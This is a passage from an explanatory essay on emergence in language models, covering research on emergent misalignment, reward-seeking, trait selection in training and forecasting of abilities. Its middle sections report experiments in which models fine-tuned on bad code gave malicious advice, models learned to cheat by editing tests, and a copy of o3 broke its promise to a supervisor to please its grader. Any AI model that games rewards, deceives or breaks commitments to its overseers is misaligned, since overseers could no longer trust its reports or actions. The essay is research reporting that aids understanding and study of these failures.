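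Models don't always write such reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

### Bad code and general malice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short extra round of training on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

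Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Learning to write security holes therefore can't explain the malice by itself, and the assistant's apparent intentions in the examples seem to have mattered. The result also differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to obey harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests.

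Fine-tuning on wrong answers in subjects other than code also caused misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

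The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect the training drew on something already in the model.

Developers don't normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident, for instance when a model passes a coding test by editing the test. Results are mixed on whether this makes a model malicious. Anthropic found strong and consistent misalignment after models learned to cheat in its real coding environments. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes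 cheating without broad misalignment.

### Villains in the training text

To find out what training had drawn on, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. They chose 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active after fine-tuning, and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

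Ten features controlled the misbehaviour best. Adding one of them, labelled the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned o3-mini models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of a model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI also affects how well a model behaves later, and that further training weakens but does not remove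 this effect.

If this account is right, the model had learned to write villains, along with other kinds of characters, before fine-tuning, and the bad examples made it more likely to answer as one. Its malicious behaviour would then be a generalisation from training data, but mostly from data that nobody had in mind when they chose the 6,000 examples.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, which looks like forgetting. But the most downvoted answers caused more, so the content mattered too. Forgetting also can't explain why Wang and colleagues saw similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

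It is doubtful that any of this amounts to a goal. Wang and colleagues completely removed the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, so the tendency is not very stable. Most of the tests also ask a model for opinions or advice, and a recommendation to rob a bank is not evidence that the model would work towards any particular outcome over many steps.

### Sudden or gradual?

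Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with how much a model had learned from the narrow data. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily, roughly logarithmically, as the loss on that data fell. They also varied the learning rate in several ways, looking for a run that learned the bad financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

Edward Turner and colleagues did report an abrupt change in 2025. They produced the effect by training only a tiny set of added parameters. The direction in which those parameters pushed the model's internal activity shifted over a short stretch of training, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. The evidence on timing is therefore mixed, although a steady rise seems more common in the larger models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

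Emergent misalignment best fits two of the five senses of "emergent", because nobody predicted it and nobody trained the model for it. Like every ability, it is also a property of the whole model rather than of any single parameter. Betley and colleagues did not claim that it appears abruptly with scale, as Wei and colleagues' definition would require. It could also be deduced in principle, since fine-tuning is arithmetic like any other training.

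Misalignment after fine-tuning has also become less surprising. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions in its later alignment scores. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona becoming more active before their tests showed any misaligned answers.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

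Emergent misalignment follows from a deliberate intervention. But in *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether ordinary models have values of their own. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and checked whether the choices fitted a utility function, which ranks outcomes by giving each one a number.

Because models don't always give the same answer, the method treats each utility as a random quantity with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

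P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others.

No utility function fits a cycle of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, with the probability falling below 1% in the largest models. They concluded that capable models form increasingly coherent value structures, some of which nobody had intended.

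The choices are hypothetical, however, and the format may create some of the preferences. A model with no preference still has to pick one outcome, so the wording or order of the options may determine its choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that small changes in format can considerably alter the results of surveys of models' cultural values.

Purely random effects of wording would make a model's choices less coherent, so they can't easily explain why coherence grows with capability. A better explanation might be that more capable models have learned more consistently what people value. They would then rank outcomes consistently when asked, whether or not the ranking guides what they do. To show that the ranking guides their actions, researchers would have to predict what a model does in real tasks from its survey answers. The reported increase in coherence with scale is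 also gradual, so it isn't evidence that values arrive suddenly.

### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, describes a model that was supposed to give a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

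Such obvious cases are rare, and a model may suspect that a prompt like this is a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed instead of what they read in the prompt:

1. They wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
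3. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each did the thing in question.

The authorities must want different things for an experiment to show which one a model is trying to please. Early experiments taught models only what one authority wanted, and the models assumed that other authorities wanted the same, so a model that followed the grader's taste might have been trying to please its users.

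They applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Which side the copies took changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

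They then made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete its work without that tool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
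|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The late copy could therefore keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

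The method passed some checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority each time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to the model rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the trained one had learned its role less thoroughly than the other two had. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also supplied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for this model and 33 for the same model without that training.

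The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from four saved copies of a single run, too few to distinguish a steady rise from a jump. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on copies of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may mean o3's training was unusual. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

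### How a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the grader pays no attention to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for all others. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of an answer. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

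ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. Flattering answers then rise from 20% to 24%, and the others become 0.95 times as likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. This can happen even if the grader rewards only accuracy, as long as the flattering answers happen to be more accurate.

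Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. If the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the change. But a trait that appears in none of a model's answers can't spread this way.

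The equation describes how a trait spreads, but it doesn't explain why some answers score better. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training is one such pressure, and that it makes reward-seeking more likely.

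A made-up example shows why. If a model practises 10 kinds of task for 1,000 rounds, it gets 100 rounds to learn a special method for each. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only one round for each, but working out what the grader wants may help in every round. In the simple mathematical model that *Physics of RL* uses, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, because they did not vary the range of tasks, but their results are compatible with it.

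Steady selection can also look like a sudden change. Suppose a behaviour starts in about 0.1% of a model's answers, and each round of training doubles its odds. The behaviour appears in 11% of answers after seven rounds, 51% after ten, and 89% after thirteen. Someone who tested the model only at the start and after every seven rounds would see the behaviour go from very rare to nearly constant in two steps.

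A developer who knows how common a behaviour is and how much reward it earns can partly forecast how it will spread during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula in which a behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to gπ(1 − π), where π is the share of answers that show it and g is its advantage in reward. A related formula, with one constant fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.79.

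There may be real thresholds too. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small models that could learn a new kind of action in an artificial world. They adopted the action and applied it generally only when the expected number of successes with it was above a certain level; below that, training just strengthened their existing behavior. The paper suggests that the change may spread to every situation at once, as when induction heads form, but nobody has examined these models' internals to check.

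### What kind of emergence is this?

The evidence that goals appear suddenly is weak. Emergent misalignment looks mostly like a generalisation from training text, since researchers can trace the features behind it to stories about villains. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 looks more like drift under selection, though its starting point may also have come from pretraining text, which describes many people trying to please examiners. In both cases, a tendency can spread well beyond the tasks that encouraged it without any sudden jump as models get larger.

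None of it suggests strong emergence. Whether or not a model feels anything, the tendencies in these experiments are patterns in its outputs, so they follow from its parameters and inputs just as its ability to add does. The Price equation makes this especially clear for traits that researchers measure from a model's answers. Soubki and colleagues derived it from the definition of an average, without assuming anything about goals. The changes that training makes to the probability of each answer fully account for the change in the trait, so no special law is needed to explain it.

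## Can an ability be predicted before any model shows it?

A model's abilities follow from its parameters, but a developer doesn't have those parameters until the model is trained. Before then, the developer has only smaller models to test, and those may fail the task completely. Researchers can now forecast some abilities despite this, but only on tasks they can name in advance, and usually only if they already have worked solutions.

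### Why zeros give no forecast

Forecasting is much easier once models have begun to succeed at a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI made such forecasts for a model with a thousand times more training compute than the models it used to make them. They write that when every existing model did no better than chance, there was no known way to predict when a larger one would do better, or whether one ever would.

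The standard method fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the small models' scores:

accuracy = σ(aC + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and a and b are constants. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has C = 20. Accuracy starts near zero, reaches 50% where aC + b = 0, and levels off near 100%. The table shows two invented curves of equal steepness (a = 2), with b = −46 for curve 1 and b = −50 for curve 2.

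| Training compute (FLOPs) | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 1.8% |

The two smaller models will probably both score zero on a test of 100 questions, whichever curve is true. The developer then cannot tell whether the largest model will get half the questions right or almost none.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a real example from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, and it predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model. That model actually scored 12%.

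A forecaster could instead track the probability that small models assign to the right answer, which often rises long before the score does. But that probability is hard to convert into a score, as the dispute over metrics showed. A forecaster could also let each model try every question many times. This takes a lot of compute, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about that many attempts at each question to register one success.

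### Giving the model part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier until small models can do some of it, and then work out how larger models would do without help. A number H, the hint level, sets how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the model sees the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
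- **Masking:** the model sees the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.3 it can read 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, influences each token that the small model writes.

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. In logit mixing, each token's score is the small model's logit plus H times the teacher's. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the small model scores the wrong one 2 points higher, so it picks the right one 12% of the time. If the teacher scores the right token 4 points higher than the wrong one, the mixed model picks it 50% of the time at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1.

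Their most detailed experiments tested Delphi, a family of open models built for studying scaling, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The models were trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. Given half the words of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%.

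Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints increased, even for models that scored close to zero without them. Larger models usually stayed ahead of smaller ones at the same hint level. More help therefore had much the same effect as more compute, so one formula could cover both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

F is a minimum score that even weak models get, and B and A are the bottom and top of the S-curve. β₁ and β₂ measure how much compute and hints, respectively, improve performance, and β₃ shifts the whole curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts hints into an equivalent increase in compute.

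Hints can show which of the two invented curves is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, let accuracy range from 0 to 100%, with no minimum score above 0.

1. At H = 0.5, suppose the 10¹⁹ model scores 27% and the 10²⁰ model 73%. Since σ(−1) is 27% and σ(1) is 73%, ten times more compute adds 2 to the number inside σ, so β₁ = 2.
2. At H = 0.4, suppose the 10²⁰ model scores 40%, which is σ(−0.4). Losing a tenth of the solution has cost 1.4, so β₂ = 14.
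3. Removing the hint entirely, from H = 0.5 to H = 0, therefore costs 7. That takes the 10²⁰ model from 1 to −6, an accuracy of 0.25%.
4. A model with a thousand times more compute gains 3 × 2 = 6, which brings the number back to 0 and the accuracy to 50%.

This is curve 1. The last two steps amount to putting H = 0 and C = 23 into the formula. The answer is right only if the exchange rate stays constant as the help falls to zero and the models grow. The rate was roughly constant in van Adrichem and colleagues' data, although more so for some model families than others.

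### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

For their best-known result, they used logit mixing with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher that could see the full solution to each problem. Using only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the 10²³-FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The standard method, fitted to the same models, gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs still left it 12 points too low. When they used only the three smallest models, the standard forecast was too high.

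This ability looks emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, because it was nearly absent from the smaller models and extrapolating from their scores did not predict it. But a different method did predict it from the same small models, so for this ability at least, a good estimate did not require training the large model.

Truncation and masking don't need a teacher. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the forecasts from the two and tested the result on Qwen and Gemma models as well as Delphi. They also added two tests, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions in many subjects. For the largest model, the average forecast was closer than the standard one in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 example it was off by 3 points, compared with 88 for the standard method. Across all the model families and tests, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

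The researchers made all these forecasts after the large models existed, and they chose the shape of the formula after looking at data from models of every size. A forecast published before anyone trained the target model would be a harder test.

The averaging may also have hidden problems. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted Delphi models, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high, so the average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled. The logit-mixing forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average when the researchers trained each small model with several random seeds, but by 10.2 points when they used only one.

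It isn't always clear what a score near zero means. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam. They ranked the models in two ways: by how often they succeeded, and by whether they succeeded at least once in a given number of attempts. The two rankings were fairly similar with 5 attempts but almost unrelated with 50. There may be no single answer to which of these models has more of the ability.

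Hinting also requires someone to choose a task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Usually someone must write out correct solutions too, and a model can't be given the first half of a proof that nobody has found. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect tests with verified, readable solutions to become harder to build as models improve. They think hints could work for longer tasks, such as operating a computer, if the model took over partway through a successful attempt, but they haven't tried to forecast performance on such tasks.

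### Earlier methods

Snell and colleagues also made tasks easier for small models, but they did it with training instead of hints. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task lets it succeed at a higher pretraining loss, and so at a smaller scale, than it otherwise would. More examples move the threshold further. They described each ability with a bent line:

accuracy = B + A · max(E − loss, 0)

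Accuracy stays at a baseline until a model's loss falls to a threshold, and then rises steadily. "Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" measured how this threshold changed with the number of fine-tuning examples and extended the trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Using only versions with 3 billion parameters, which had barely begun to succeed at the tasks, they predicted the thresholds seen in versions with 7 and 13 billion. Their predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. The predictions extended to about four times the compute for MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice the compute for the other two.

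They also forecast that LLaMA 2 models would start solving a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. The largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion, so they couldn't check. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they warn that their method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

A third approach uses models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between the models, and one of these, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then fitted sigmoids that predicted performance on other tasks from the three scores.

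Four of the tasks, including three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian, came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The sigmoids predicted the performance of stronger models from that of weaker ones much better than training compute did. Compute is a poor guide across model families because some developers get much more ability from the same number of operations.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than a forecast made in hindsight because they couldn't adjust the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet. But the weaker models in these tests were often already doing slightly better than chance. The method can predict how quickly an ability will grow after its first traces appear,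 which is a weaker achievement than predicting the ability before any model shows it.

The last method starts from pretraining loss. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 saved copies of models and found that loss on general text predicts loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. On one science benchmark, loss on the correct answers followed a steady trend even in models that never scored above chance. The relationship changed substantially when they used different training text, but hardly at all when they replaced the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network.

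Two models trained on the same text should therefore do about equally well on a task if their losses are equal, which agrees with what Du and colleagues found. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues predict only the loss on the correct answer, and a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A developer who changes the training text between models also has to measure the relationship again.

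### How often the laws hold

Many tasks don't follow a simple law. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the other 28, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, rose and fell, got worse, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

Small changes in an experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one research group's scores went up and down as loss fell, while another group's followed a regular trend. The groups had set up the test differently, for example by offering different numbers of answer options. In another case, researchers compared two collections of web text for training a model to answer questions about conversations. Which collection looked better depended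 on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

The 39% figure measures how often one simple type of formula fitted the results of one study, so it doesn't mean that the other 61% of abilities are unpredictable. Hints might help with tasks where scores stay flat and then shoot up, because scores with hints show a trend that scores without them don't. They are less likely to help with tasks on which larger models do worse. The paper acknowledges that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

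Even the law for loss, the most reliable part of the subject, is easy to miss in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using many different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 they saw one but couldn't extrapolate it well, and it was accurate only with 256.

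Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations at random has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model will therefore often look worse than it should, and a line fitted through both will be too steep. Even with thorough tuning, small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

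### Why a good law doesn't give a date

All these methods predict what a model will be able to do at a given size, training compute or loss. To predict when such a model will exist, a forecaster also needs to know how fast developers will get there. If an ability appears once the loss falls to ℓ*, and the loss is now ℓ and falling by r a year, then

years to wait = (ℓ − ℓ*) / r

In 2026, r changed abruptly at OpenAI. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026)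 calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Suppose a forecaster had known at the start of 2026 that 0.76 was the threshold and that OpenAI's loss was about 0.9. At the old rate, the loss would have taken more than six years to reach 0.76. At the new rate it took about eleven months, and OpenAI had such a model by November. A forecaster who assumed the old rate would have predicted the ability correctly but dated it more than five years too late.

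Scaling laws did not predict this. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, the formula L = a·C^(−b) makes the loss fall by the same percentage every year, so each fall is slightly smaller in absolute terms than the last. The loss falls faster only if compute grows faster or training methods improve, and the formula predicts neither.

The fast decline could be a period of catching up and may not last. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years' worth of research at once. This fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said about a model from around March 2026. The measurements could also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact and that OpenAI admits its test sample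 is small, but thezvi doubts that this explains the change.

The threshold ℓ* is just as hard to know in advance. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, but that phrase doesn't name a testable ability. Two models with the same loss may well have the same abilities, but a developer has to build the first one to find out what they are, unless someone has made a forecast for the particular task.

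Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and from training models to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

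Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov compared open models trained to reason that had equal pretraining loss, and found that newer ones scored higher on an index of general ability. Their scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of the progress would have continued even if pretraining loss had stopped falling. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' models.

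Loss can also improve faster than measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while two indexes of general ability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A forecaster who knew only the loss would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and might then have expected too much from the fall in loss in 2026.

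## Which lessons of the history carry over to AI, and which do not?

Broad knew physics well when he made his mistake about silver chloride. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) reports that he followed the latest science closely and lectured on relativity at Bristol, where the young Paul Dirac heard him. The same paper calls the British emergentists' story a "salutary warning" to people who make large claims for emergence. Readers could take it as a warning against at least four mistakes, though AI differs from chemistry in ways that change what the warnings mean.

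### Mistaking a gap in knowledge for a gap in nature

Broad admitted that he was relying on the chemistry of his day, but he still took chemists' failure to deduce silver chloride's properties as a reason to think that nobody could. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Emergent Properties* (not the Stanford entry of the same name) makes the general point that nobody can know that a property is unpredictable, only that people can't predict it with their current abilities.

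Something similar has already happened in AI. In 2023 nobody knew how to predict when models that scored no better than chance would start to succeed. Methods from Snell et al. and van Adrichem et al. can now predict this for at least some abilities.

One historical episode is a small sample, though, and Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute even what ended it. Some explanatory gaps also remain open, so counting only the ones that closed would overstate how often gaps close. Nobody has deduced the smell of ammonia, and philosophers still argue about the shapes of molecules.

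But the lesson doesn't depend on how many gaps have closed. A failure to derive something is good evidence that nobody can derive it only if people would probably have succeeded had it been possible. Suppose chemists in 1925 had a 5% chance of deriving a compound's properties, assuming those properties did follow from the parts. Failure was then 95% likely if the properties were derivable and certain if they weren't, so it should have raised the odds of emergence by a factor of only 1.05. If scientists with a mature theory would have had an 80% chance, their failure multiplies the odds by five. (The percentages are invented.)

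Explanatory gaps that remain after a century of quantum mechanics therefore deserve more weight than the gaps Broad pointed to. Interpretability research is young, and its most complete explanations are of tiny networks, so its failures on large models are weak evidence of a permanent gap. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík quotes the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the many experimental results in AI that researchers don't fully understand, a situation some people compare to physics in the early twentieth century. Those physicists were about to discover quantum mechanics, but AI researchers may not be about to make a comparable discovery.

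### Using the word as an explanation

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts statements of the form "X emerges from Y" if Y is a specific model, as when chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms. He objects to the noun "emergence" when people say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon and think they have explained it. He argues that the phrase, taken literally, applies to everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent doesn't explain it. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can't predict anything new about minds.

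He suggests deleting the word from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. "Addition is an emergent ability of GPT-3" passes this test if the speaker is using Wei and colleagues' definition, because the word then adds a claim about smaller models' scores. "GPT-3 can add because addition emerged with scale" fails, since it only repeats that the larger model can add. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition doesn't need the word. A researcher can use the explanation to identify which parts of the network can be removed without harm.

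Yudkowsky compares emergence with vitalism, the idea that a special force animates living matter. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, he quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who thought life's influence on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky calls the vital force a curiosity-stopper because it had no parts to investigate and its defenders took pride in not understanding it. A vitalist couldn't predict, without checking, whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it.

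This comparison fits Alexander's natural piety and Morgan's advice to bow the head, but it fits Broad poorly. The Stanford entry *Emergent Properties* notes that the emergentists rejected vital substances. Broad also made clear that deriving silver chloride's properties from laws chemists had learned elsewhere would refute his claim about it. Even vitalism may have had more content than Yudkowsky allows. He writes that it suffered a major blow when Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, by ordinary chemistry. One reader pointed out that vitalism must have predicted something if evidence could damage it.

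Other readers replied that scientists use "emergent" to describe things, not to explain them. Calling a bee colony's behaviour emergent, for instance, means that the queen doesn't direct it. In a discussion of a later post, *The Reality of Emergence*, one commenter says that "consciousness is an emergent property of neurons" is new information only to someone who expected single neurons to be conscious, but feels like an explanation to everyone else. Another replies that the word is still useful for disagreeing with people who think a soul produces consciousness. There is also a complaint that people switch between a definition so weak that even the distance between two oranges is emergent, which they use when challenged, and the suggestion that any large enough tangle of neurons is bound to become conscious.

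Readers also complained that Yudkowsky had picked an easy target. He quoted Kelvin on vitalism but engaged with no philosopher of emergence. I think they were right, but that his warning is still good for AI. Havlík discusses a study in which Li and colleagues examined language models' internal states to demystify delayed generalisation, and he objects that explaining emergence mechanistically is "not a satisfactory goal". He considers emergence a natural process and wants researchers to study what happens inside networks, but anyone who took that objection as advice would have no reason to look for something like the clock method.

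### Predicting that something will turn up

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about what happens as models grow. The weak scaling hypothesis is the scaling law for loss, and it would be false if the loss stopped falling. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model ten times larger does nothing new, a proponent can still expect new abilities from the next one.

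A claim like the strong hypothesis can be tested without naming any ability in advance, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A researcher could collect 200 tasks on which every current model scores at chance, and predict that a model with ten times the compute will beat chance on at least 20 of them. A supporter could still reply that it is unfair to demand a list of abilities, because the hypothesis asserts that they are unpredictable. The hypothesis might also be true even if nobody can test it. But since a prediction like the researcher's could fail, the trouble is with how people have stated the hypothesis, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves say only that it is unfalsifiable in its current form.

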